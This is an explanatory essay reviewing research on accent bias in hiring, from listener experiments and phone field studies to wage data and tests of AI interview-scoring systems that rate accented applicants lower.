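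The recordings also allowed a rough test of whether better evidence reduces bias, because half of the questions required legal knowledge and half were about general professional skills. An answer that shows legal knowledge should be better evidence of whether someone will make a good lawyer, and so leave less room for stereotypes. This apparently held for older Midlands listeners, who marked down Multicultural London English only on the general questions. Older southern listeners marked down both London accents on both kinds of question.

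These subsamples are small, and the contrast between them could be chance. Legal content may also help less here than the theory suggests, because most members of the public can't tell whether an explanation of tort is correct. They can hear that it sounds technical, but that is much weaker evidence.

The team also used a questionnaire to measure how much listeners minded appearing prejudiced. Those who minded more gave everyone higher ratings. Among the older listeners in the South and Midlands, only those who minded less marked the London accents down. The others may have judged the speakers more fairly, or they may have had the same reaction and kept it out of their ratings.

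In a further experiment, listeners moved a slider to show how well a candidate was doing as he spoke. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether listeners react to particular sounds, such as "fing" for "thing", or to the accent as a whole. Their preliminary analysis suggested that listeners classified the speaker almost as soon as they heard the accent, and that expert content could then soften the effect. Levon, Sharma and Ye (2022), in *Dynamic Sociolinguistic Processing*, describe such judgements as inference under uncertainty. This is similar to economists' accounts, in which a listener starts with an expectation about the group and revises it as evidence arrives.

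### Sixty-one lawyers and 200 recordings

For the lawyer experiment, the team wrote a good and a poor answer to each of ten interview questions. The same ten young men recorded all 20 answers, which made 200 recordings. A separate panel of legal professionals rated the written answers beforehand and confirmed that the good ones were better. (The project's own accounts put the size of this panel at 20, 25 and 40.)

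The evaluators were 61 lawyers and graduate recruiters with hiring experience, who had worked in the law for an average of 13.7 years. Most came from six large international firms. As in the public survey, each heard ten answers, two in each accent, and never the same speaker or question twice. A computer randomly chose the good or the poor version of each answer. The difference in quality was subtle, and Levon and colleagues hoped this would stop lawyers from hiding a bias by raising their ratings for certain accents. The subtle difference also makes the test demanding, because even a small accent penalty could push a good answer in one accent below a poor answer in another.

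The lawyers rated the good answers higher than the poor ones whatever the accent. They showed no significant preference for RP or General Northern English when judging expertise, and no consistent bias against the working-class accents. The most persuasive part of the result is that their ratings closely matched those of the panel that had only read the answers, since readers can't be influenced by an accent. If the accent had led the lawyers to rate good answers in Estuary English as mediocre, their ratings should have differed from the readers' ratings.

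Among the good answers, the lowest individual ratings by far went to speakers of Estuary English and Multicultural London English. Levon and colleagues suggest that a few lawyers may be strongly biased against these accents. If the most extreme ratings fell on accents at random, the two lowest would go to this pair one time in ten, so the pattern is suggestive but not strong evidence of this. Such bias would matter in practice, because one hostile interviewer can get an applicant rejected even if the average interviewer is fair.

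The lawyers also found RP speakers slightly less likeable. Accent Bias in Britain's *Results* quotes one interviewee who admitted to a possible prejudice against an "extremely posh, aristocratic voice". The lawyers may have expected more of RP speakers too, and been harder on them when they fell short. In either case, the lawyers' preference about whom to work with went against RP speakers, while the usual stereotype about competence favours them.

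### How far to trust the lawyers' result

The meta-analysis from Freie Universität Berlin found no evidence that human resources managers were less biased than other people. The British lawyers could be an exception, or the experiment could have failed to detect a penalty.

Each of the 61 lawyers heard every accent twice, giving 122 ratings per accent. Levon and colleagues present the result in words and a graph, without an effect size, so it helps to estimate what the experiment could have detected. If all the ratings were independent and differed only by chance, the gap between two accents would have a standard error of about 0.13 standard deviations. The experiment would then detect a penalty of d = 0.46, the average in interview studies, about 95% of the time, and a penalty half that size only about 44% of the time.

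Those figures are based on the assumption that the two men who represented each accent were typical of it. If voices with the same accent vary in appeal with a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance of detecting the average penalty falls to about 50%.

The experiment is even weaker at detecting interactions, although it was designed to look for them. Each accent received only about 61 ratings of good answers and 61 of poor ones, so the standard error of the difference between the two accent gaps is 0.26, twice that of the overall gap. For the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction, the gaps for good and poor answers would have to differ by about 0.72 standard deviations, or 1.4 points if ratings have a standard deviation of 2. It could easily miss all three unequal patterns in the table above.

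The lawyers may also have guessed the study's purpose, because they heard ten men with five conspicuously different accents answer questions for the same kind of job, and their firms knew they were dealing with university linguists. Sharma and colleagues tried to distract the lawyers from this purpose by varying the answers and presenting the exercise as a way to develop interview training materials. Lawyers who minded appearing prejudiced gave higher likeability ratings, so some were probably adjusting their ratings to avoid that impression. But they did not rate competence any differently, which is some evidence that the competence ratings were sincere.

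The participants were volunteers, mostly from firms willing to let researchers in. Lawyers told the team that attention to bias had grown quickly in law firms, and the participating firms may be ahead of the rest. The candidates were all men with British accents. The meta-analyses found larger penalties for women, and Spence and colleagues found larger ones for foreign accents, so this experiment used the kind of candidate least likely to face a penalty.

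Even if the lawyers were unbiased, their profession may not be the reason. The younger members of the public showed no penalty either. Someone with 13.7 years in the law is probably in their late thirties, so many of the lawyers may have been young enough to rate the accents equally whatever their job. The project found no effect of age among the lawyers, but 61 people is a small sample for detecting one. The two experiments also gave listeners different tasks. Members of the public heard one version of each answer, while lawyers heard answers that varied in quality, so they had something besides the accent to listen for.

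Levon and colleagues think that lawyers have biases but can suppress them. A simpler possibility, based on the theory of signals, is that lawyers learn more from the answer. A lawyer who hears someone explain tort knows at once whether the explanation is right, so has less need to guess competence from the accent. If this is the reason, the result might not apply to a human resources manager assessing an engineer. This reason would also fit the meta-analytic finding, since being a professional recruiter would help only when the recruiter knows the subject.

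The researchers say that their experiment covers only how people judge short answers. They could not conclude that RP speakers have no advantage in hiring, because firms also judge "cultural fit", often in informal conversation. Lawyers told Sharma and colleagues that appointments become less formal for more senior roles. A firm may know far more about a candidate for partner than about a trainee, yet the hiring process may leave more room for bias because nobody is comparing answers to set questions.

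Accounts from elsewhere in the profession are less encouraging. Legal Futures' *Accent bias still holding back regional barristers, research finds* reports that academics from two English universities found that barristers with regional accents still face bias from clients and colleagues. These accounts don't show how common the bias is. But the barristers' colleagues have had years to assess them, whereas the lawyers in the experiment had 20 seconds and instructions to listen to the answer.

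### Warning evaluators about accent bias

If the lawyers did well because they were aware of the need to be fair, a warning might help other people do the same. The British team tested this on 480 members of the public, who each rated an RP speaker, an Estuary speaker and a speaker of Multicultural London English for an entry-level job at a law firm.

The researchers divided the participants into six groups and gave five of them a message before the recordings. They told one group about accent bias, asked another to commit to ignoring irrelevant information such as accent, and asked a third to commit to objective criteria. They warned a fourth group that its members would have to justify their decisions, and reminded a fifth of the benefits of diversity. The sixth group received no message.

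Accent Bias in Britain's *Reducing bias through training* found that, of the messages tested, telling people about accent bias most consistently reduced the gap between RP and the other accents. Each of the other messages worked only for some participants or some candidates, and none increased the gap. The team therefore recommends briefly reminding interviewers beforehand that interviewers in the UK tend to favour standard accents, and asking them to concentrate on knowledge and skills.

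A reminder costs almost nothing, but the evidence that it works is thin. If the groups were equal in size, each had 80 people. Even if half of the variation in ratings came from some people being more generous than others, which the comparison removes, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction only if it were about d = 0.44 or larger. That is almost as large as the average accent penalty. The ranking of the five messages is therefore uncertain, and the most effective one in this sample may have come first partly by chance.

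People may also have reacted to the warning by simply adding points for non-standard accents. They had just read that interviewers favour standard accents and then heard three speakers with different accents, so they could easily guess what the researchers wanted. A smaller gap between accents would look like success whether people had judged the answers better or only added points.

The accent-by-quality design could show whether a warning improves recruiters' judgement or just raises their ratings of every Estuary answer. Suppose a recruiter rates good Estuary answers 6.5 instead of 7.5, and rates poor ones fairly at 5.5. If the warning makes the recruiter add half a point to every Estuary answer, the average gap disappears, but the good answer still gets only 7, while the poor one gets 6, more than the same answer in RP. A warning that improved judgement would raise the good answer's rating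 and leave the poor one's unchanged. The warning experiment can't show which happened, because nobody in it heard good and poor versions of the same answer.

It also tested members of the public, not recruiters. In the video-interview experiments described earlier, a warning about poor connections did not stop people from marking candidates down for them.

### Good work in prestigious jobs

Researchers in Canada and Brazil have used a similar design with foreign accents and found more signs of an interaction. *Accent Bias in Professional Evaluations* summarises the Canadian study, in which residents of Calgary heard native speakers of English and of Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, play workers doing their jobs well or badly. Some of the jobs were prestigious (doctor, lawyer, professor) and others were not (cleaner, salesperson, server).

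Listeners rated the Tagalog speakers lower overall, but rated the two groups as equally competent when the job had low prestige or the speaker did it badly. The accent penalty fell on Tagalog speakers who did a prestigious job well, as in the table's third row, where good answers earn less credit. The researchers suggest that listeners thought of Tagalog speakers as suited to low-paid work. If so, showing competence exposed the speakers to the penalty instead of removing it.

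The Brazilian study repeated the experiment with 60 listeners in the southern state of Santa Catarina. They heard three native speakers of Portuguese and three of Spanish, all women. In the good version of the doctor's script, the doctor leaves a patient a message, explaining some test results in plain language and saying a prescription is ready. In the poor version, she uses jargon and sounds unsure of the results. Thirteen other people had read the scripts and rated the good professionals 8.4 out of 9 for effectiveness and the poor ones 5.2, a far bigger difference than the British lawyers had to detect.

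Listeners did not rate the Spanish speakers significantly less competent than the Portuguese speakers in any combination of job and performance. But in prestigious jobs, such as doctor, a good performance raised the Spanish speakers' competence ratings only about 60% as much as the Portuguese speakers', measured on the log-odds scale of the researchers' statistical model. In low-prestige jobs, such as cleaner, it raised the Spanish speakers' ratings about 40% more than the Portuguese speakers'. Listeners seem to have given the foreign speakers less than full credit for good work only in the prestigious jobs.

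The lack of an overall penalty is less reassuring than it sounds, because the researchers adjusted for how strong each accent seemed. Listeners rated the Spanish speakers' accents far stronger than the Portuguese speakers', and rated people with stronger accents less competent, so the adjustment removes much of the accent penalty before the two groups are compared.

The interactions may also be less certain than the paper implies. The standard errors are around 0.07, which is very small for 351 ratings by 60 people and roughly what one would get by treating each rating out of 100 as 100 separate yes-or-no judgements. If the model was fitted this way, the true margins of error are several times wider, and the difference in credit for good work in prestigious jobs could be due to chance. With only three voices per group, that difference could also reflect how well particular women acted.

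### When accent competes with other information

The Canadian and Brazilian listeners learned about competence from how someone worked, but a recruiter may have other reasons to discount an accent. In *To hire or not to hire*, Kuyucu, Erden and colleagues (2026) varied both the applicant's CV and the job. They asked 391 Turkish-speaking university students to assess candidates for tutoring jobs in English or maths. The candidates spoke English with either a standard American or a Turkish accent.

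Each CV implied that the candidate belonged to one group or the other, and some candidates' accents didn't match their CVs. Whatever the CV implied, students rated the candidates with American accents as more competent and preferred them, even as maths tutors. The students shared a first language with the Turkish-accented candidates, so favouring their own group can't explain the result.

The preference for an American accent in an English tutor is easy to understand, since pupils may want to learn that pronunciation. It is harder to justify for maths, although students may have reasoned that someone with an American accent had attended a better school. The experiment can't rule this out, because the CVs gave cues about group membership, not mathematical ability. It shows that accent can outweigh information about group membership, but not whether accent would outweigh a maths grade.

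Evidence from customer service suggests that clear information can reduce accent bias. Sharma and colleagues describe an American experiment by Wang and others in which people rated the service in mock encounters lower when the employee had an Indian accent. The gap grew when the service the customer wanted was unavailable, and shrank when the employee explained more explicitly why. Customers apparently penalized the accent most when something had gone wrong and they had little other explanation for it.

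Evaluators learn more from knowing a candidate personally than from a CV or an explanation. In *Familiarity Determines Whether Accent Affects Attitudes and Behaviors of the Listener*, Chinese students were choosing members for a college painting society. They watched four candidates on a screen, two classmates and two strangers, who each spoke either standard Mandarin or Mandarin with a Henan province accent. Two recruitment experts judged the candidates' answers to be about equally good.

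Students were more willing to recruit strangers who spoke standard Mandarin, rating them 3.35 on a scale up to 5, compared with 2.77 for strangers with the Henan accent. For classmates, the ratings were 3.38 and 3.15, so the gap was about 60% smaller, at 0.23 instead of 0.58. The researchers say the effect of accent vanished for classmates, but the margin of error on the remaining gap runs from about −0.17 to 0.63. With 26 listeners, they can't distinguish no penalty from one as large as the penalty for strangers. The listeners said they understood both accents almost perfectly, so difficulty understanding the speakers can't explain the penalty.

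A second study replaced the video with a conversation. Another 26 students talked to each of four partners for about five minutes and then decided how much money to put into a shared account, which paid off only if the partner also contributed. They invested 3.07 less with strangers who had the Henan accent than with strangers who didn't. Among classmates, the difference was 0.69. (The units are unclear, because the average investments were between 14 and 17 although each player had only 10 yuan.) The conversation didn't remove the penalty for strangers, but it covered general topics such as pollution, from which a listener would have learned little about whether a partner was trustworthy.

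The experiments are less relevant to real acquaintances because the classmates were actors working with the researchers, and those who played Henan speakers did not normally speak with that accent. To explain the change, the researchers told students that candidates drew lots to decide which accent to use. Students therefore had good reason to ignore a classmate's Henan accent, since it was obviously put on, whereas a stranger's accent at least revealed where the person might come from.

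The smaller penalty for classmates may mean that students relied on what they already knew about them, as the researchers suggest, or that they didn't treat the accent as real because it was assigned by lottery. The researchers recommend repeating the study with people who naturally have a regional accent. A manager who has worked with a colleague from Henan for a year would not have the lottery as a reason to discount the accent.

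## Callbacks and pay outside the laboratory

In almost all the experiments described so far, the evaluators knew researchers were studying them, and little depended on their choices. Field experiments avoid both problems by having people with different accents contact employers who have real vacancies and don't know they are taking part.

Researchers who study real hiring calls give up some control. They can script the caller's opening line but can't control the employer's reply, and a caller who gets a curt answer may sound less friendly for the rest of the conversation. They also can't ask employers what they think of a caller's ability without revealing the experiment, so they can't check whether employers' beliefs are accurate.

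### Phoning German employers

In an experiment by Schmaus and Kristen (2021), trained callers phoned German employers between October 2014 and October 2015 to ask whether an advertised job was still available. The experiment varied whether the caller had a Turkish name and whether the caller spoke with a Turkish accent. A Turkish name did not lower the rate of positive replies, but a Turkish accent did. Employers more often told callers with the accent that the job was already filled.

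Whether a job is still open doesn't depend on who calls, so some of these employers were probably making excuses. The callers could not have known this, and neither could real applicants.

To find out why employers did this, Schmaus and Kristen combined the replies with details from the job advertisements and company websites, official figures on the supply of workers, and survey data on anti-immigrant attitudes. The results suggested that employers disliked the callers' ethnic group. Schmaus and Kristen found no sign that employers were worried about understanding the callers. They also found no sign of statistical discrimination, but say they can't rule it out.

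The evidence for dislike is indirect, since the attitudes were measured in a general survey, not among the employers who took the calls. People hostile to immigrants probably also have a low opinion of their abilities, so false beliefs could produce the same pattern. Dislike of Turkish people also doesn't easily explain why the name made no difference, because a Turkish name reveals a person's background too.

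Perhaps employers didn't catch the name on the phone, or perhaps they inferred more from the accent. Dollmann, Kogan and Weißmann (2024) point out in *When your accent betrays you* that people who migrate later in life tend to have stronger accents. An employer could therefore use an accent to guess how long applicants have lived in Germany and where they went to school. An employer who preferred German qualifications might then practise statistical discrimination, turning away a caller with a Turkish accent but not one with only a Turkish name.

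These callers had offered no evidence of competence, so the experiment measures the penalty when employers know least about the applicant and can't show whether a good CV would have reduced it. But an applicant who hears that the job has gone will probably never send a CV.

### What pay data can show

Pay reflects many decisions by employers who know their workers far better than a recruiter knows a caller. But people with different accents also differ in schooling, family background and where they live, and any of these could affect their pay. Economists therefore use regression to compare workers with the same measured characteristics, which they call controls. They usually analyse the logarithm of the wage, in which a gap of 0.1 means a difference of about 10% at any level of pay.

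*The Wage Penalty of Regional Accents* (Grogger, Steinmayr and Winter, 2020) uses a German national survey in which interviewers rated each person's regional accent from none (like a newsreader) to very strong. About 13% of the workers had a medium or stronger accent. They earned €13.94 an hour on average, compared with €17.62 for everyone else. Only 14% of them had gone beyond secondary education, compared with about half of the others.

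In *Speech and Wages* (2018), the American economist Jeffrey Grogger studied speech and pay among young men in the United States. Interviewers recorded the men answering a job-interview question and describing their happiest moment of the past year or so. Listeners, usually six per man, then guessed each man's race and region from the recordings. Grogger counted a Black man as having mainstream speech if fewer than four of the six listeners thought he was Black, and 29% of the Black men met this criterion. He counted a Southerner as having mainstream speech if fewer than four listeners thought he was Southern.

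The men may have differed in grammar as well as accent. Linguists counted the grammatical features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak, in about half of the recordings. Adjusting for this count hardly changed the pay gap, so the gap seems to have more to do with how the men sounded than with their grammar.

The table shows how much more the mainstream speakers earned in each study, in logs, as the researchers added controls. Standard errors are in brackets.

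| Controls | German workers | Black American men | Southern American men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schooling, experience and other basic facts | 0.176 (0.057) | 0.136 (0.043) | 0.086 (0.033) |
| Plus test scores and family background | 0.190 (0.057) | 0.109 (0.043) | 0.061 (0.032) |
| Plus location | 0.194 (0.057) | 0.119 (0.044) | 0.034 (0.033) |

The German pay gap was 0.238 before any controls. Differences in schooling, experience, sex and the ability to speak English explain about a quarter of it. Adding scores on tests of maths and financial knowledge made the remaining gap slightly larger. Maths scores can't explain the gap because workers with regional accents did as well in maths as the others, despite having less schooling. With all the controls in the table, they earned about 18% less than the others, with a margin of error from about 8% to 26%.

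Among Southern men, more than half of the gap disappeared. The men who sounded most Southern were much more likely to live in the countryside, where living costs and wages are lower, so Grogger concludes that the gap mostly reflects location. But the gap among Black men remained when Grogger allowed for test scores, childhood family income, the mother's education and location. Adding measures of personality, skin colour and arrests made little difference.

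Black men with mainstream speech earned about 2% less than similarly qualified white men from outside the South, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other Black men earned about 14% less. The sample also included 21 white men whom most listeners took to be Black, and they earned about 15% less than other white men. The group is tiny and includes some Southerners, but their lower pay can't be due to being Black.

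In these studies, the researchers had the test scores and the employers generally didn't, so the studies do not show that the accent penalty survives good evidence of ability. For example, two law trainees, one with an RP accent and one with an Estuary accent, might both score 82 on a test that their employer never sees. The employer has to guess their ability and may rate the Estuary speaker lower. If the employer then pays that trainee less, a researcher who adjusts for the score will find a pay gap, even though the employer might have paid both trainees equally after seeing their scores.

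### What the controls leave out

Confidence, family connections and school quality could all be correlated with accent and affect pay, and the surveys measure them poorly or not at all. Grogger explains that such differences are hard to remove because children pick up their accents from other children, before the end of puberty. To isolate the effect of speech, researchers would have to change some children's playmates without changing anything else that might affect their later pay.

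An American housing programme called Moving to Opportunity offered poor families vouchers to move to better-off areas. According to Grogger, other researchers found that children who were young when their families got the vouchers used less African American Vernacular English and later earned more, while older children changed neither their speech nor their earnings. This fits the idea that speech affects pay, but the younger children also spent more years in better schools and on safer streets.

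In one of two attempts to deal with unmeasured differences, the German team calculated how large the penalty would be if those differences biased the estimate as much as the measured ones did, and if the two together explained all the variation in pay. The penalty fell from 0.194 to 0.108. That is reassuring if the assumptions are roughly right, but nobody can check them.

For their second method, they calculated how many people who had grown up within about 40 kilometres of each worker remembered classmates with strong accents. Those classmates should affect the worker's own accent, since children in the same area tend to sound alike, but should have little other effect on the worker's pay. This method gave penalties of 0.18 to 0.22, close to the original estimate, but the standard errors were between 0.13 and 0.18, so the results are also compatible with no penalty.

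Pay could also affect accent, if people who get good jobs learn to speak like their new colleagues. Grogger had recordings of 34 Black men from both 2006 and 2011. Of the 25 whose speech was not mainstream in 2006, only two had mainstream speech in 2011, while four of the nine who began with mainstream speech had lost it. The sample is too small to settle the question, but it shows no sign that working life made these men sound more mainstream.

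### Jobs that involve more talking

Accent may also affect which jobs people get. In Germany, workers with regional accents were about 15 percentage points less likely than comparable workers to work in the third of occupations with the most face-to-face contact, and 11 points more likely to work in the third with the least. Among Black American men, those with mainstream speech were more likely to work in jobs that require a lot of persuading and negotiating.

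Grogger and colleagues take the German pattern as evidence against discrimination by employers. They argue that an employer who dislikes an accent would dislike it in any job, so workers with that accent would have no reason to avoid particular occupations. They think it more likely that customers or colleagues object to the accent, or that it makes working with other people harder. But they consider only employers who dislike the accent, and an employer who believes that people with regional accents are bad with clients would produce the same pattern by keeping them out of client-facing jobs.

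Occupation explains only a small part of the American gap. When Grogger compared men in the same broad occupation and industry, the premium for mainstream speech was still 0.104. Grogger attributes the premium to the kinds of jobs these men do, and it was larger in jobs with a lot of interaction (0.228) than in others (0.070). But that difference could be due to chance, and the pattern disappeared when Grogger widened the high-interaction group from the top quarter of jobs to the top third.

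Applicants may also avoid jobs where they expect their accent to count against them. A phone experiment can't detect this, because the researchers choose which jobs to ask about. Dollmann and colleagues studied it using recordings of almost 2,000 people aged 19 to 21 in Germany who were immigrants or had immigrant parents or grandparents. Each read a text aloud, so the researchers didn't have to rely on people's ratings of their own accents. Those with stronger foreign accents tended to be in occupations where language skills were less important. The evidence that they had chosen these paths themselves was mixed.

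Dollmann and colleagues also tested for statistical discrimination. They reasoned that employers who often meet people with foreign accents should judge them more accurately and hold the accent against them less. They found no such difference and concluded that their data did not support statistical discrimination. But experience with a group corrects only false beliefs about it, so an employer whose low expectations were accurate would keep using accent as a guide.

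### Whether the penalty fades as employers learn

Employers learn about their workers by watching them work, so if they use accent only to guess at ability, they should rely on it less each year, as they do when they have a better test. Altonji and Pierret (2001), in *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination*, developed a way to detect this in pay data, although they studied schooling and race, not accent.

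Their test needs one characteristic that employers can see from the start, such as years of schooling, and one that researchers can see but employers can't, such as a score on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which the American military uses to screen recruits. To apply the test to accent, suppose a firm knows that its RP trainees have an average ability of 7 and its Estuary trainees 6, and sets pay by its estimate of each person's ability. Take one trainee from each group whose true ability is 8. At first the firm rates them 7 and 6. After a few years it gives the evidence from their work a weight of 0.8 and the group average a weight of 0.2, so the ratings become 7.8 and 7.6. The gap between these equally able trainees has shrunk from 1 to 0.2.

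The gap between the two groups' average pay hasn't changed, though, because the firm was right about the averages. A researcher who looked only at average pay by accent would see a constant penalty and might mistake it for dislike. To see the penalty fade, the researcher has to compare people with the same hidden test score and allow the score's effect on pay to grow over time as employers find out what it measures.

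As with better tests, the gap in average pay would also shrink if the firm had wrongly believed that accented trainees were less competent. A gap caused by dislike, or by managers underrating what accented trainees say in meetings, would never close.

Altonji and Pierret tested the theory on 2,976 young American men. At the start of their careers, men with higher test scores earned no more than others with the same schooling. Ten years later, men whose scores were one standard deviation higher earned about 7% more. Over the same period, the extra pay associated with each year of schooling fell from about 8% to 6%, a drop that was only borderline statistically significant. When Altonji and Pierret held the effect of test scores constant over time, the effect of schooling hardly changed, as the theory predicts.

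Altonji and Pierret found that Black and white men with the same test scores and schooling earned about the same when they started work, but a gap of about 13% opened over the next ten years. They infer that employers were not making full use of race to guess productivity. Using race this way would be illegal in the United States. They warn that other explanations are possible, such as less access to training and promotion for Black workers, or more discrimination in senior jobs. A pay gap between accents could grow for similar reasons, particularly where senior staff spend more time with clients.

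No one appears to have run this test on accent. The nearest evidence comes from checks that the wage researchers did for other purposes. In the German study, the penalty was 0.289 for workers under 35, 0.302 for those aged 35 to 50, and 0.091 for those over 50. The drop among the oldest workers would fit slow learning by employers, but the difference between the age groups could easily be chance. Employers should also learn most in a worker's first years, yet the penalty was no smaller at 35 to 50 than under 35. Older workers also grew up at a different time, when their accents may have carried a different stigma.

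In the American data, the premium for mainstream speech was 0.119 for all the Black men and 0.163 for those aged at least 28. It showed no sign of fading with age, though the men were all in their early thirties or younger. Grogger also compared the first and last jobs of men whose two jobs were at least five years apart. Men with mainstream speech had about the same edge in getting highly interactive jobs at the end as at the beginning. If employers had kept the other men out of such jobs because they underestimated them, one would expect that edge to shrink.

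Neither check allows the effect of a test score to change with experience, so neither can separate employers' accurate guesses about skill from dislike of how workers speak. The American survey has the data needed for the full test: speech recordings, test scores from the respondents' teens, and pay over many years. Its respondents are now in their forties, so researchers could follow the pay penalty for much longer than Grogger did.

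Even the full test would miss some of the harm, because pay data leave out applicants whom employers turned away on the phone. Workers with accents may also start in jobs where they rarely deal with clients, so their managers have little chance to find out that they would be good with them.

### Attention to TED talks

*Public Speakers With Nonnative Accents Garner Less Engagement* compares 5,367 TED talks, using software to analyse the speakers' voices, words and appearance. The researchers found that talks by speakers with non-native accents attracted less engagement. ASU News' *Why the voice behind the message changes how we perceive it* (2026) reports that talks by speakers with stronger accents got fewer views and likes even after the researchers controlled for the speaker's fame, race and gender, the topic and emotional tone of the talk, and other features of the voice.

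The researchers also ran an experiment, because non-native speakers may give talks that differ in ways the software can't measure. According to ESSEC Knowledge's *Does your accent shape your impact?*, a Canadian-Iranian speaker recorded the same talk in a North American accent and a Persian one, and American listeners engaged more with the North American version. The words can't explain the difference in this matched-guise design, but the result comes from a single speaker.

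In one respect the talks are a good test of whether the penalty persists despite evidence of competence, because TED's organisers have already chosen the speakers and viewers can hear several minutes of their ideas. But viewers are deciding what to watch, not whether a speaker is competent. They may stop because an unfamiliar accent is tiring to follow, even if they think the speaker is brilliant. They also lose little by switching to another talk, whereas an employer who passes over a good candidate may end up with a worse one.

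View counts are also a rough measure of how people react to an accent. Most viewers click on a talk before they hear the speaker, so the accent can affect views mainly through what earlier viewers did, such as sharing the talk or abandoning it. A website that recommends popular talks could turn a small initial difference into a large one. The gap in views therefore can't be converted into an accent penalty in hiring.

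## How AI systems score accented applicants

Software can score applicants' recorded interview answers before any person listens to them. In Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), the information scientist Allison Koenecke says that many Fortune 100 companies use HireVue, a tool that transcribes and scores recorded answers. Researchers can test such software for accent bias more easily than they can test people, because they can have the same system score the same answer in any number of accents.

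### Scoring the transcript or scoring the sound

Some systems transcribe the recording with speech-recognition software and then score the transcript, now often with a large language model (LLM). Others use an audio language model, which processes the recording directly.

An accent can change a transcript-based score only by changing the transcript. If a Nigerian applicant explains tort and the software writes "taught", the transcribed answer looks muddled. The transcript also preserves the applicant's grammar and word choice, which aren't part of accent but often go with it. A model that scores the audio directly may make the same mistake, but it can also give a correctly recognised sentence a lower score because of how it sounded.

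### Errors in the transcript

Engineers measure speech recognition by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) compares several recognisers on Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech. An older system, wav2vec2-large, had an error rate of 25.2% for Indian accents, 23.3% for African accents and 16.4% for American accents. A newer one, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, had rates of 7.8%, 8.0% and 5.8%. At these lower rates, the transcript of a 200-word answer would have about 16 errors for a speaker with an African accent and 12 for a speaker with an American accent.

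Newer systems do not always have more similar error rates across accents. The larger version of IBM's Granite speech model had an error rate of 16.1% for African accents and 10.6% for American ones, while the smaller version had rates of 10.0% and 8.3%. An employer would have to test the recogniser it uses.

In the signal model, transcription errors have two effects. They add noise, which makes good and poor answers harder to tell apart, and they lower scores on average, because a random error rarely improves an answer. The second effect works like a biased reading of the evidence, even if the scoring program treats every transcript identically. HireVue's chief science officer told Axios that its assessments judge candidates only on job-related skills. A program designed to do that could still mark applicants down for transcription errors.

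Transcription errors affect human judgments too. *Lost in Transcription* replaced the audio of TED talks with AI-generated voices in different accents and found that errors in the automatic subtitles lowered viewers' ratings of both the speaker and the content. A recruiter who checks the software's score against the transcript may therefore make the same mistake.

### What remains when the voice is gone

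If two applicants say the same words and the transcripts are accurate, a text-based system cannot penalise either for accent. But real applicants say different things. For *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) collected recorded interviews from 100 Indian university students and 100 job seekers in the UK and Ireland whose first language was English. Each answered five general questions. The researchers transcribed the answers with Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, replaced names and places with placeholders, and had two LLMs, GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5, score the transcripts from 1 to 5 as a recruiter would.

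Technical problems reduced the sample to 99 Indian and 95 British transcripts. GPT-4o and Gemini both rated the British transcripts higher on hireability, overall impression and storytelling. The published test statistics imply that, given one random transcript from each group, GPT-4o would rate the British one more hireable about 76% of the time and Gemini about 80%, counting ties as half.

The two groups gave different answers, so this gap is not an accent penalty, and some of it may be deserved. All the Indian participants were aged 18 to 23, while half of the British group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. The gap was largest for storytelling, where experience would help most. The researchers had no human ratings of the transcripts, so they could not check whether recruiters would have seen the same difference.

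After adjustment for vocabulary, sentence length, readability and how often the speaker hedged or sounded certain, the British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability, with a margin of error from about 0.28 to 0.61. But none of these measures captures the quality of an answer, so the adjustment would not remove the advantage of a British applicant who described a successful project over an Indian applicant who described a dull one.

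Whisper's transcription errors could also have contributed. The researchers checked 30% of the transcripts by hand and found that most errors were in names, which they had replaced anyway. They accept, however, that subtler errors may have affected the Indian transcripts more.

In a second test, they put names suggesting different genders, regions and castes into 50 of the Indian transcripts. Region and caste made no significant difference to GPT-4o's scores, and a small effect of gender did not hold up in follow-up comparisons. A reaction to Indian names is therefore unlikely to have caused the main gap, but an LLM can pick up a speaker's background in other ways. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found that cues to race, gender and age in a user's writing changed LLMs' answers to questions on subjects including medicine, law and salaries.

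An employer who switches from audio to transcripts therefore removes only the effect of sound. That would be enough for the two law applicants with identical answers, but applicants who learned English in Delhi and Leeds would still phrase their answers differently, and the employer would have to decide which differences matter for the job.

### The same script, scored for content

In *The Cost of Sounding Different*, published in October 2026 at EMNLP, a language processing conference, Ahia and co-authors at the University of Washington had four audio models score identical scripts spoken in five accents. The models gave separate scores from 1 to 7 for content and delivery. The Google and OpenAI models scored Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower than American and British ones, according to *Accent bias*, an article on the technology news site GeekWire (Schlosser, 2026). Content scores differed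 by accent even though the models could transcribe the speech accurately.

The content score matters most because it should reflect only the applicant's answer. The scorer has heard the whole answer, so the average for the applicant's accent group adds no useful information. A human recruiter's hireability rating of an Estuary speaker mixes what the recruiter expects of Estuary speakers, how much the recruiter would like to work with one, and how good the answer seemed.

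Suppose a model scores the content of the contract-and-tort answer 5.5 in a British accent and 5.2 in a Nigerian one. Because the words are the same, the 0.3-point difference directly measures biased reading of evidence, the error called b in the earlier formula. Experiments with people can usually only infer b from changes in the accent penalty. The experiment with British lawyers came closest to testing it directly, and their ratings closely matched those of a panel that had only read the answers.

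Accurate transcription matters to this argument because a low score would be justified if the model had misrecognised half the words. It isn't conclusive, because a model that transcribes well on request may not use the words equally well when scoring. But that would also be a failure to use the evidence properly.

If a model gives both marks in one reply, a low mark for delivery may also pull down the mark for content, much as bad handwriting can lower an essay's grade. Researchers could test for this by asking for the content mark alone. Scoring the written script as well would show whether the Nigerian speaker had lost 0.3 points or the British speaker had gained them.

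The delivery scores are harder to interpret. If foreign speakers read more slowly and the scoring instructions reward a lively pace, a lower score may be correct by the employer's own standard, though that standard may not suit the job.

A longer interview would not remove this kind of error. A recruiter who sees only a score of 5.2 can't tell that the accent lowered it, though one who listened to the answer might suspect it. An applicant who meets one prejudiced interviewer may do better at the next firm, but an applicant whom a model scores too low would face the same error at every firm that uses it.

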